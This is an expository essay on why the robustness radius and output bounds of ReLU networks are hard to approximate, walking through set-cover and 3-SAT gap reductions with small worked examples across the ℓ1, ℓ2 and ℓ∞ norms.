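# Inapproximability of the robustness radius and output bounds of neural networks

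## Robustness radius, output bounds and what it means to approximate them

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes can change its decision when an input changes very slightly. For example, an image classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy whose pixels differ by amounts no viewer would notice. The robustness radius of a classifier at an input is the size of the smallest change that alters its decision, so proving that the radius is large proves that no small change to that input will alter the decision. Computing the radius exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, a very widely used kind. No known method is fast on every such network, and most computer scientists expect that none will be found. Engineers therefore work with proved estimates. The general theory of hard optimisation problems provides the tools for studying whether a fast method can guarantee that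 its estimates are close to the true radius.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants (the biases) and applies a simple function to each result. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. A single ReLU together with its weights is called a neuron, which is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise.

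Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network with two inputs and three neurons that computes the larger of the two inputs. Subtracting its output from 1 turns it into a small classifier:

F(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2) = 1 − max(x1, x2)

Let the decision be "yes" when F is positive and "no" otherwise. At the input (3, 2) the neurons take the values 1, 2 and 0, so F = −2 and the decision is "no". It flips only when both inputs drop below 1, which means lowering the first by more than 2 and the second by more than 1. The size of that change depends on the norm, the rule for measuring a list of changes:

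- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 2 + 1 = 3.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: √(4 + 1), about 2.24.
- The ℓ∞ norm keeps only the largest single change: 2.

These three numbers are the robustness radius r0 at (3, 2) in the three norms. r0 is an infimum because F is 0 at the point (1, 1) and the decision there is still "no", but it flips at points just beyond. A network with many classes produces one score per class, and F becomes another class's score minus the predicted class's score. The robustness radius is then the smallest of the radii computed for each of the other classes.

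A certified radius is a number r together with a proof that r is at most the true robustness radius r0. Zero is always a valid certified radius, but a useless one. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) measures the quality of a certificate by its approximation ratio, r0 divided by r. A perfect certificate has ratio 1, and a ratio of 10 means that the true radius is ten times the certified one.

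### From output bounds to the radius and back

An output bound is a proved upper or lower limit on a network's output over a set of inputs. The set is usually a ball, which contains all inputs within some distance ε of a given input. If an upper bound on F over the ball is zero or less, no input in the ball flips the decision, so ε is a certified radius.

This gives a way to find r0 by bisection, given an oracle that decides, for any ε, whether F turns positive somewhere within distance ε. For the example in the ℓ∞ norm, the search starts from the range 0 to 4. The answer is no at distance 2 and yes at 3, 2.5 and 2.25, so the range closes in on 2. Each query halves the range, so twenty queries shrink it to less than four millionths. Conversely, knowing r0 is enough to answer the oracle's question for every ε, because F turns positive within distance ε exactly when ε exceeds r0.

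In practice, an output bound that is easy to compute replaces the oracle. The crudest one bounds each neuron separately and adds up the worst cases. In the example, for ε between 0.5 and 2, the first neuron is at least 0, the second is at least 2 − ε, and the third is 0, which gives F ≤ ε − 1. The true maximum of F over the ball is ε − 2. Bisection with the crude bound stops at 1, a valid certified radius with approximation ratio 2. The bound is loose because it combines the minima of the first two neurons, although the first is smallest when x2 is high and the second when x2 is low. Convex relaxations are more careful versions of the same idea. They replace the network with an easier problem that allows all of the network's true behaviour and some false behaviour.

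The Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of output change to input change, also gives a certificate. The maximum of two numbers changes by at most the larger of their two changes, so L = 1 here in the ℓ∞ norm. The decision can't flip until F rises from −2 to 0, which requires an input change of at least 2/L = 2. This certificate equals the true radius. In the ℓ1 norm, L and the certificate are the same, but the true radius is 3. Overestimating L gives a smaller but still valid certificate. For example, multiplying the largest row sums of the two weight matrices gives L ≤ 2 × 3 = 6, which certifies an ℓ∞ radius of only 1/3.

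The two problems are interchangeable only when solved exactly. If a network's output is −0.01 across a wide region before it turns positive, an output bound with an error of 0.02 may fail to certify any of that region. A small error in the output then becomes a large ratio between the true radius and the certified one. Hardness of approximation therefore has to be proved separately for the radius and for the outputs.

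### What verifiers promise

A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if it always returns "holds" or "violated" given enough time, and incomplete if it may stop at "unknown". The scoring rules described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reflect how much the field values soundness. A correct "holds" or "violated" earned 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 points.

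The obvious complete method checks every combination of active and inactive neurons, of which there are up to 2^n for n neurons. Within each combination the network is linear, so linear programming solves the remaining problem quickly. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, for which 2^300 is about 10^90. Its solver considers a neuron's two cases separately only when it has to, which avoids nearly all of these combinations, but Weng and colleagues report that a single data point could still take a few hours. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines fast output bounds with the same kind of splitting.

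Rounding complicates soundness in practice. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but real networks and verifiers round their numbers. The 2026 organisers let a counterexample overrule another tool's "holds" only if it met the specification with no tolerance when a fixed reference program ran the network. Ladner and colleagues concede that cases very close to the boundary still depend on how the numbers are rounded.

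### P, NP and the hardness of exact verification

Complexity theory studies how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of its input, here the number of digits needed to write down the network, the input point and the radius. The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning time at most a fixed power of the input size. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether some round trip along the roads on a map visits every town exactly once. This problem is in NP because a proposed trip is easy to check, although finding one may be hard.

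A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also lies in NP. The usual proof of hardness is a reduction, which translates a problem already known to be hard into the new one in polynomial time. All such results are conditional on P ≠ NP, which remains a conjecture. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, complexity theorists have regarded that statement as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

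Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues stated this result for the question of whether some input satisfying given linear constraints produces an output satisfying others. They reduced 3-SAT to it, the problem of whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause of a formula, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or negated variables. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired two flaws in the proof. First, Katz and colleagues had used the input itself as the short proof of a "yes" without showing that it has few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of active neurons, from which linear programming can find a suitable input. Second, a component meant to force inputs close to 0 or 1 also allows other values. Sälzer and Lange replace it with one that computes |x − ½| − ½, which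 is zero only at 0 and 1. They also show that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer and a single output, and that it can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

Their one-layer construction turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables into a network with an input x for each variable. The network computes the sum of all |x − ½|, minus a penalty ReLU(1 − s) for each clause, where s adds up the clause's three terms (x for a variable, 1 − x for a negated one). Every input ranges from 0 to 1, which gives the ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point with all coordinates ½. The first sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1, and at such a point the penalties are all zero only if every clause contains a true term. So the output reaches n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and a fast way to compute the maximum output over a ball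 would solve 3-SAT. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) reach the same conclusion in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* for maximising a ReLU network's loss over a box, where a single call to an exact optimiser solves the decision problem.

Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. Deciding whether a network is robust, meaning that no violation exists, is the complementary problem and lies in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) show in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that this problem is coNP-hard even for two layers and one output, for any input region that contains an open set. The distinction hardly matters for running times, since an algorithm for one problem also solves the other if its yes and no answers are swapped.

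### Approximation and gaps

The maximum output can be hard to compute exactly but easy to approximate. For a formula with 1,000 variables, the network just described has a maximum output of 500 if the formula is satisfiable. If the formula is unsatisfiable but some assignment violates only one clause, the maximum is still at least 499. An approximation guaranteed only to within 1% could not distinguish these cases, so the proof does not rule out a fast algorithm with that guarantee.

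To rule out approximation, one needs instances whose optimal values differ widely between "yes" and "no" answers. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, a salesman must visit n towns and return home by the shortest tour. An algorithm has approximation ratio α if its tour is never more than α times as long as the shortest. The road-map question from above, which is NP-complete, can be turned into a salesman problem by setting the distance between two towns to 1 if a road joins them and to αn otherwise. If a round trip along the roads exists, the shortest tour has length n. If none exists, every tour uses at least one distance of αn, so it is longer than αn. With 10 towns and α = 3, the shortest tour has length 10 in the first case and at least 39 in the second. An algorithm with ratio 3 must return a tour of length at most 30 in the first case and cannot in the second, so the length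 of its tour answers the road-map question. The same argument works for every fixed α. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for the general salesman problem guarantees any constant factor.

A translation of this kind, called a gap reduction, turns a hard yes/no problem into instances whose optimal values differ by a fixed factor depending on whether the answer is yes or no. For the robustness radius r0, Weng and colleagues use instances with a threshold t where either some change of size at most t flips the decision, or no change of size up to αt does. Suppose a fast verifier always returned a certified radius r with approximation ratio below α. In the first case, r ≤ r0 ≤ t. In the second, r0 is at least αt, so r is greater than t. Comparing r with t would therefore tell the cases apart, and if that is NP-hard, no such verifier exists unless P = NP. Certifying from below is no easier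 than estimating from above, because multiplying a certified radius by its guaranteed ratio gives an upper bound on r0.

Gaps are easy to create in the salesman problem because the long hops can have any length. Most problems don't allow this, and their gaps usually come from the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem of the 1990s. In the form that Weng and colleagues use, the theorem gives a polynomial-time method for turning a logical formula into a list of tests, each of which reads only a constant number of bits of a proposed proof. If the formula is satisfiable, some proof passes every test, and if it isn't, no proof passes more than half of them. This creates a factor-of-two gap in the number of tests passed, which further reductions can carry over to other problems.

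NP-hard problems differ widely in how closely fast algorithms can approximate them. The knapsack problem asks for the most valuable selection of items under a weight limit. Rounding the values to a grid makes it possible to get as close to the optimum as desired in polynomial time, though a finer grid takes longer. MAX-CUT asks for a division of a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Placing the points one at a time, each on the side that cuts more of its links to the points already placed, always achieves at least half the optimum. For set cover, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element, the best factor that a fast algorithm can guarantee grows with the logarithm of the number of elements. For the general travelling salesman problem, no fast algorithm can guarantee a constant factor.

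If the robustness radius can be approximated as closely as knapsack, a fast verifier could certify a radius within 1% of the true one on every network. If it is as hard to approximate as the travelling salesman problem, a fast verifier can still be sound, but there is no guarantee on how far its certified radius falls below the true one. Where between these two cases does the radius of a ReLU network fall?

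## The set-cover proof that the robustness radius is hard to approximate

Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the ℓ1 robustness radius of a ReLU network within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of neurons, ln is the natural logarithm, and o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. So no such algorithm can guarantee a constant ratio for all networks, or even a ratio of 0.99 ln n, which grows with the network. The proof translates each set-cover problem into a network whose radius is proportional to the size of the smallest cover, so approximating the radius is at least as hard as approximating set cover.

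### How closely fast algorithms can approximate set cover

A set-cover instance consists of n elements and d sets that together contain all of them. The running example has elements 1, 2, 3 and 4 and sets A = {1, 2}, B = {3, 4}, C = {2, 3} and D = {4}. No single set contains all four elements, but A and B together do, so the smallest cover has size 2.

The greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the set that contains the most elements not yet covered. *Set Cover (unweighted version)* proves a bound on how many sets it needs. Suppose there are n elements and the smallest cover has k sets. At every step, these k sets together contain all the remaining elements, so at least one of them contains at least 1/k of those elements, and the greedy choice covers at least as many. After s steps, at most n(1 − 1/k)^s elements remain, which is less than n·e^(−s/k). Once s reaches k ln n, fewer than one element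 remains, so the cover is complete. With 1,000 elements and a smallest cover of 10 sets, the greedy algorithm needs at most 70 sets.

*Greedy Set-Cover Algorithms* (Young, 2008) gives a sharper guarantee of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the size of the largest set. For the small instance this is 1.5, and the greedy algorithm can reach that ratio. Sets A, B and C tie for the first pick. If the algorithm picks C, it still needs A to cover element 1 and either B or D to cover element 4, so it uses three sets instead of two.

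Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, proved that for every fixed ε > 0 it is NP-hard to approximate set cover within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n. Melder (2021), in *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results*, traces the twenty years of work behind this theorem. Lund and Yannakakis ruled out factors below a quarter of log n in 1994, and Feige raised the threshold to the full ln n in 1998, both under assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP. Moshkovitz then weakened the assumption to P ≠ NP plus a conjecture, and Dinur and Steurer proved as much of the conjecture as her argument needed.

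Their starting point is a problem called label cover, which supplies the initial gap. An instance is a graph whose links each join a left point to a right point, and the task is to give each point a label. Each link has a rule that translates left labels into right labels, and a labelling satisfies the link if the translated left label matches the right one. Dinur and Steurer showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish instances where some labelling satisfies every link from instances where no labelling satisfies more than a fraction 1/(log s)^c of them, where s is the size of the instance and c is any constant. They make the fraction this small by parallel repetition, which bundles several links into one test that requires all of them to be satisfied. The labels in a bundle may depend on the whole bundle, so the fraction of bundles satisfied is not simply the product of the fractions for single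 links. Before their work, it was unknown whether repetition still helps when the fraction is already close to zero.

A second step turns the labels into sets. Each right-hand point has q neighbours and gets its own block of m elements. The construction cuts each block into q parts, in a different way for each label. Choosing a label for a left-hand point means choosing a set. That set contains one part of each neighbouring block, taken from the cut for the translated label.

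- If some labelling satisfies every link, the q neighbours of a block supply the q parts of a single cut, which fill the block exactly. One set per left-hand point is then enough to cover everything.
- If every labelling fails on nearly all links, the parts mostly come from different cuts and overlap much as random parts would. Each one covers only about 1/q of what the earlier ones left over, so filling a block takes nearly q ln m parts instead of q.

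The smallest cover is therefore larger in the second case by a factor of at least (1 − 4/q) ln m. Dinur and Steurer choose m = s^q, which makes the blocks so large that ln m is almost ln n, where n is the total number of elements. Increasing q brings the factor as close to ln n as desired.

### A network with on-off inputs

Weng and colleagues first prove their theorem for networks whose inputs can only be 0 or 1. The network has one input u_j for each set, and u_j = 1 means choosing that set. It has one hidden neuron for each element i and one output neuron:

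v_i = 1 − ReLU(1 − the sum of u_j over the sets containing i)

F = ReLU(v_1 + … + v_n − n + 1)

Each v_i is 1 if at least one chosen set contains element i, and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if all n of these values are 1, and 0 if any of them is 0. In the small instance, choosing A and B makes all four values 1, so F = 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. Choosing B and C leaves out element 1, so the values sum to 3 and F = 0.

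At the all-zero input, no set is chosen and F = 0. Flipping the decision requires switching on the inputs for all the sets in a cover, and the ℓ1 size of the change is the number of inputs switched on. The radius therefore equals the size of the smallest cover, so an algorithm that approximates one approximates the other with the same ratio.

This network no longer works when inputs can take any real value. For example, with three elements and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, the smallest cover has size 2. Setting all three inputs to 0.4 gives each v_i the value 0.8, because every element lies in two sets. Then F = 2.4 − 3 + 1 = 0.4, so the decision flips after a total change of only 1.2. This corresponds to selecting 0.4 of each set. Linear programming finds the smallest fractional selection in polynomial time, so the radius of this network is easy to compute with real inputs.

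### The construction for real inputs

The second network prevents fractional choices. It again has one input u_j per set, and it uses a small number δ = 1/d, where d ≥ 2 is the number of sets:

- For each set j, t_j = −max(0, δ − u_j) + max(0, u_j − 1 + δ).
- For each element i, v_i is the maximum of t_j over the sets containing i.
- The output F is the minimum of all the v_i.

As u_j goes from 0 to 1, t_j rises from −δ to 0, stays at 0 over the middle of the range, and rises to δ at the end. t_j is positive exactly when u_j is greater than 1 − δ. At the all-zero input every t_j is −δ, so F = −δ and the decision is "no".

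The proof has two halves, which complexity theorists call completeness and soundness. Soundness here refers to the reduction and is unrelated to sound verifiers.

**A small cover gives a small change that flips the decision (completeness).** Let k be the size of the smallest cover. Raise the inputs of its k sets to 1 and leave the others at 0. Every element then lies in a set with t_j = δ, so every v_i is δ and F = δ > 0. The total change is k, but raising each of these inputs to any value above 1 − δ is enough to make its t_j positive. The total can therefore be as close as desired to k(1 − δ), which gives r0 ≤ (1 − 1/d)k.

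For soundness, we show that any change that flips the decision gives a cover. Suppose F is positive at some input. Then every v_i is positive, so every element lies in some set j with t_j > 0, and therefore u_j > 1 − 1/d. These sets form a cover, so there are at least k of them. Each adds more than 1 − 1/d to the ℓ1 size of the change, so the total is greater than (1 − 1/d)k.

Together the two halves give an exact formula for the radius at the all-zero input:

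r0 = (1 − 1/d) × (size of the smallest cover)

Weng and colleagues state a slightly weaker result. Their gap is smaller by the factor 1 − 1/d because they use the change of size k in the first half and the bound with 1 − 1/d in the second. This factor approaches 1 as d grows, and the exact formula avoids it. They also consider only inputs between 0 and 1, although their definition of the problem allows any real input. The argument above covers every real input, since a value below 0 or above 1 adds to the size of the change without making any other t_j positive.

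The small instance has d = 4, so δ = 0.25 and the formula gives r0 = 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. A few inputs show how the network behaves:

| Inputs (A, B, C, D) | ℓ1 size of the change | v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4 | Output F | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | −0.25 | no |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | no |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | no |
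| 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 1.6 | −0.25, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.25 | no |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0 | 1.6 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | yes |

Three of these changes have size 1.6, but only the one concentrated on A and B flips the decision. The evenly spread change leaves every t_j on its flat stretch, and the change to B and C leaves element 1 uncovered.

The theorem now follows. Take one of Dinur and Steurer's instances, in which either some cover has at most t sets or every cover has more than αt, with α = (1 − ε) ln n. The corresponding radius is either at most (1 − 1/d)t or more than α(1 − 1/d)t. Building the network takes polynomial time, since it needs only a few neurons for each membership of an element in a set. A polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the radius within α would therefore distinguish the two cases, which is NP-hard. The theorem assumes only P ≠ NP. Weng and colleagues also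 stated a corollary about running times that assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI has since refuted that hypothesis.

The maximum and minimum gates make the problem hard. Even without the t_j, the simpler function "minimum over elements of the maximum u_j, minus ½" is positive exactly when the sets with u_j above ½ form a cover. Its radius at zero is therefore half the size of the smallest cover, and the same hardness proof applies. So the result does not depend on the wide region where Weng and colleagues' network outputs exactly 0.

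### Why lower bounds are as hard as upper bounds

An approximation algorithm for set cover, such as the greedy one, returns a cover, whose size is an upper bound on the smallest size. A verifier instead returns a lower bound on the robustness radius. Weng and colleagues show that it doesn't matter whether the bound is upper or lower when the algorithm has a guaranteed ratio α.

Multiplying a certified radius by α turns it into an upper bound with the same ratio, as in the gap argument for verifiers. Conversely, if an attack algorithm always finds a change that flips the decision and has size at most αr0, dividing that size by α gives a number between r0/α and r0, which is a certified radius with ratio α. Each conversion takes one multiplication or division, so a fast algorithm for either task gives a fast algorithm for the other.

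For example, if the greedy algorithm picks C, A and D in the small instance, its cover has size 3, and a change slightly larger than 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 can flip the decision. The greedy cover for this instance is guaranteed to be at most 1.5 times the size of the smallest cover, so 2.25/1.5 = 1.5 is a certified radius. In this case, it equals the true radius.

The theorem therefore applies to attacks as well as to verifiers. No fast attack can guarantee that, for every network, it will find a change at most 0.99 ln n times the size of the smallest one. Ordinary attacks have no guaranteed ratio, so we can't divide the size of the change they find by that ratio to get a lower bound on the robustness radius. If an attack fails to find a small change, one may still exist.

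Because of the conversion, the greedy algorithm also approximates the radius within a factor of 1 + ln n for every network built from a set-cover instance, and division turns its answer into a certificate with the same guarantee. Ruling out a larger factor therefore requires different networks.

### Neurons, monotonicity and size

In the theorem statement, n is the number of neurons, but in the proof it is the number of elements in the set-cover instance. These numbers are nearly equal for the on-off network, which has one neuron per element plus an output neuron. They differ for the real-valued network, because a maximum or minimum gate is not a single ReLU. Three neurons can compute the larger of two numbers, and a maximum of many numbers needs a tree of these three-neuron networks. For the small instance, which has four elements, the t_j take 8 neurons, the next layer takes 11 (three pairwise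 maxima, plus two neurons that pass on the value for element 1), and the minimum takes 9, for a total of 28 ReLUs.

The true number of neurons, N, is roughly proportional to the total number of memberships, which is at most n times d. If d is known only to be at most some fixed power of n, then ln N may be several times ln n, and the proof rules out only an approximation factor of a constant times ln N.

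Dinur and Steurer's instances allow a stronger conclusion because they have far fewer sets than elements. The number of sets, d, is at most about s², where s is the size of the label-cover instance, while the number of elements, n, is at least s^q. With q = 500, d is at most about n^0.004. The number of neurons, N, is then at most about n^1.004, and ln N exceeds ln n by less than one percent for large instances. Since q can be arbitrarily large, an approximation factor of (1 − ε) ln N remains hard to achieve for every fixed ε, so the theorem holds for the true number of neurons. Weng and colleagues do not carry out this count.

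The hard networks are also monotone: raising an input never lowers the output. This holds because each t_j never decreases as u_j increases, and maxima and minima preserve this property. An attacker therefore knows which direction to change every input, and the only difficulty is choosing which inputs to change when the ℓ1 norm limits the total change. In the ℓ∞ norm, raising every input by the same amount is no larger a change than raising one, so the radius of the same network is 1 − 1/d for every set-cover instance and is trivial to compute.

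The weights of these networks are chosen to encode a set-cover problem, not learned from data. The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible networks, so it is consistent with good results on trained ones. Weng and colleagues report in the same paper that their fast certification methods, including Fast-Lin, came within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact radius on small trained networks. An approximation guarantee for trained networks would have to rely on a property of theirs that the set-cover networks lack, such as a limit on the weights or on how the layers combine.

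The proof also relies on extremely large networks. Dinur and Steurer's construction needs q to be about 500 to reach 0.99 ln n, so the number of elements is at least s^500. This is polynomial, as the theory requires, but nobody could build such a network even for s = 10. Because the logarithm grows slowly, 0.99 ln n doesn't pass 100 until n is around 10^44. The theorem therefore excludes a guaranteed ratio of 100 only because the guarantee would have to hold for networks of that size. For a network with a billion neurons, 0.99 ln n is about 20.5. The set-cover proof leaves open whether a fast verifier could always certify at least one twenty-first of the true ℓ1 radius on networks up to that size.

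## Why larger factors are ruled out too, and how the norm matters

The logarithmic factor in Weng and colleagues' theorem comes from set cover, which a greedy algorithm approximates fairly well. No such algorithm limits a proof that encodes 3-SAT formulas as networks. With one extra input, this proof rules out factors that grow exponentially with the size of the network, in every norm, whereas the set-cover proof depends heavily on the norm.

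### The set-cover network in other norms

Weng and colleagues state their theorem only for ℓ1. Their network also has a simple radius in every other ℓp norm, which raises the absolute changes to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root. With d sets and a smallest cover of size k, the cheapest way to flip the decision is still to raise k inputs just past 1 − 1/d, so

r0 = (1 − 1/d) × k^(1/p)

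For the four-set instance, where k = 2, the radius is 1.5 in ℓ1, about 1.06 in ℓ2 and 0.75 in ℓ∞.

If the smallest covers of two instances differ by a factor of α, their robustness radii in the ℓp norm differ by a factor of only α^(1/p). In ℓ2, the proof therefore rules out approximation only up to a factor of about the square root of ln n, which is 4.5 for a billion neurons, compared with 20.5 in ℓ1. In ℓ∞ the two radii are equal, so the proof doesn't rule out any approximation factor above 1.

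But exact verification is still hard in ℓ∞. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) reduce 3-SAT to attacking a ReLU classifier that computes the formula. They conclude that deciding whether an input change of at most a given size alters the classifier's decision is NP-complete in every ℓp norm, including ℓ∞. A similar encoding gives a result about approximation.

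### A network with a distant fallback

The network has one input y_i for each of the n variables in a 3-SAT formula. In each clause, an unnegated variable contributes y_i − 3/4 and a negated variable contributes 1/4 − y_i. The value of a clause is the maximum of its terms, and G(y) is the minimum value over all clauses.

G is positive somewhere exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A satisfying assignment, written as zeros and ones, gives every clause a term equal to 1/4, so G = 1/4 there. Conversely, suppose G is positive at some point. Call a variable true if its input is above 3/4 and false otherwise. Every clause has a positive term, and that term is true under this assignment, so the formula is satisfied.

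The search for a flip starts at the all-zero input, where every variable is false. If that assignment satisfies the formula, the 3-SAT question is already answered and no network is needed. Otherwise, some clause contains only unnegated variables, and G = −3/4 at zero.

The radius of G alone is infinite when the formula is unsatisfiable, and an approximation ratio means little there. One more input s and a large number M make it finite:

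F(y, s) = max(G(y), s − M)

Raising s just past M now always flips the decision. If the formula is unsatisfiable, nothing else flips it, so r0 = M in every norm. If the formula is satisfiable, raising the inputs of the variables that a satisfying assignment makes true just past 3/4 is enough, so r0 is at most 3n/4 in ℓ1 and therefore in every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1.

For example, let M = 1,000 and take the formula "(a or b) and (not a or not b)", with shorter clauses for simplicity. Making a true and b false satisfies it, so the radius is 0.75 in every norm. Adding the clauses "(a or not b)" and "(not a or b)" makes the formula unsatisfiable, and the radius rises to 1,000.

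By the usual gap argument, a polynomial-time verifier whose approximation ratio is always below M/n could be used to solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. M can be exponentially large because writing it down takes only about log₂ M bits. Let N be the number of neurons. Setting M = n × 2^(p(N)) for any polynomial p shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the robustness radius within a factor of 2^(p(N)) in any ℓp norm.

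The argument needs only that it is NP-hard to decide whether G is positive anywhere, and that if it is, it is positive at some point not too far away. Both hold for much shallower networks. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that the decision is NP-hard for a single hidden layer, by encoding a graph problem in a network that is negative at zero. If the network's output is positive anywhere, it is positive at a point whose coordinates are at most about the cube of the number of vertices in the graph. Adding ReLU(s − M) to the output keeps the network at one hidden layer, and the radius is again either polynomial in the size of the graph or at least M. Approximating the radius within an exponential factor is therefore NP-hard even for one hidden layer.

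### The closest published results

This argument for the radius does not seem to be in print, but it follows quickly from the hardness of deciding whether a network has a positive output. The nearest published theorem is in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026). A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that would have produced a requested output, such as the change that would get a rejected loan application approved. Artelt and colleagues score each change by the squared error of the resulting output plus a constant times the cost of the change. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best score within a factor of 2^p(n) for networks with n nodes and one hidden layer.

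Their proof also uses 3-SAT and a huge number M, but here M creates a gap in the error, and the distance plays almost no part. The network outputs 0 if the input encodes a satisfying assignment and at least M otherwise. M is so large that any answer within the allowed factor of the optimum must have an output of 0, and so must satisfy the formula.

Artelt and colleagues remark that giving the cost term a small enough weight relative to the error term turns their problem into finding the smallest change that flips the decision. The exponential factor does not carry over to that problem, because their inputs are binary. With D binary inputs, any such change has an ℓ1 size between 1 and D, so always answering 1 has a ratio of at most D. They leave open the case of continuous inputs, where the fallback network can place a flip exponentially far away.

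Minimum Ones, an older and closely related problem from logic, is the problem of finding a satisfying assignment with the fewest true variables. The ℓ1 radius of G at zero is exactly 3/4 of that number, for the same reason that the set-cover network's radius is proportional to the size of the smallest cover. Kann (2000), in a compendium of optimisation problems, lists the version in which each variable has its own weight in the sum being minimised as NPO-complete, which makes it as hard to approximate as any optimisation problem in NP. The fallback input s acts like a variable with weight M in that sum. When all variables have equal weight, Minimum Ones is complete only for problems whose values are at most polynomial in the size of the instance. This suggests that the factor for the radius should drop from exponential to polynomial if no single input can absorb a huge change.

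### Inputs with a limited range

An engineer could object that the distant flip is an artefact because no pixel can rise to 10^30. This objection depends on how far the inputs can move, so limiting the network's weights and biases does not answer it. If M = 2^p, a chain of p neurons that each halve s replaces the threshold M with a threshold of 1, leaving no large numbers in the network.

Suppose every input must stay between 0 and 1. The single input s can then give way to K inputs that all have to rise together:

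F = max(G(y), min(s_1, …, s_K) − 3/4)

The minimum prevents a high input from compensating for a low one. If the formula is unsatisfiable, all K inputs must exceed 3/4, and the ℓ1 radius is 3K/4. If it is satisfiable, the radius is at most 3n/4. Therefore, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below K/n.

The input dimension D is n + K. With 100 variables and K = 100³ = 1,000,000, the network has about a million inputs and the factor is 10,000. In general, K = n^c gives a factor of n^(c−1), which is roughly D^(1−1/c). Since c can be any constant, this rules out a factor of D^(1−ε) in ℓ1 for every fixed ε > 0.

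This factor can hardly be increased. F equals −3/4 at zero and has Lipschitz constant 1, because taking maxima and minima does not increase the constant. So 3/4 is always a certified radius, and its approximation ratio is at most K, which is less than D.

Other questions about explaining a network's decision show the same pattern. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) studies how to find the smallest set of input components relevant to a decision. Choosing all d components trivially gives a factor of d, and the paper proves that doing better is hard in general. For ReLU classifiers, *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) shows that two versions of the smallest sufficient reason, a set of input features that is enough to support the decision, are hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1−ε).

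In ℓ2 the bounded network's factor shrinks to about √D. In ℓ∞ it disappears, because raising all K inputs by the same amount gives the same distance as raising one. A gap in ℓ∞ instead requires shrinking the part of the network that encodes the formula. Let the terms be y_i − 3δ/4 and δ/4 − y_i for a small δ, and let a single fallback input s flip the decision only above 1 − δ/2. The ℓ∞ radius is then 3δ/4 if the formula is satisfiable and 1 − δ/2 if it isn't. The factor is about 4/(3δ), so it depends on how small a difference between inputs the network can respond to.

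With digital inputs, δ cannot be arbitrarily small. Marro and Lombardi define fixed-size fixed-precision spaces, in which every input takes the same number of bits and different inputs are at least some minimum distance apart. Most image formats fit this definition. If pixel values are multiples of 1/255 between 0 and 1, setting δ = 1/255 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 for satisfiable formulas and 1 for unsatisfiable ones. Approximating the radius to within any factor below 255 is therefore NP-hard. A factor of 255 is trivial to guarantee, since every change has a size between 1/255 and 1.

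The following factors are out of reach for polynomial-time algorithms if P ≠ NP:

| Network | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set cover, n neurons | (1 − ε) ln n | about √(ln n) | none |
| One fallback input with unlimited range, N neurons | 2^p(N) | 2^p(N) | 2^p(N) |
| Many fallback inputs between 0 and 1, D inputs in total | D^(1−ε) | about √D | none |
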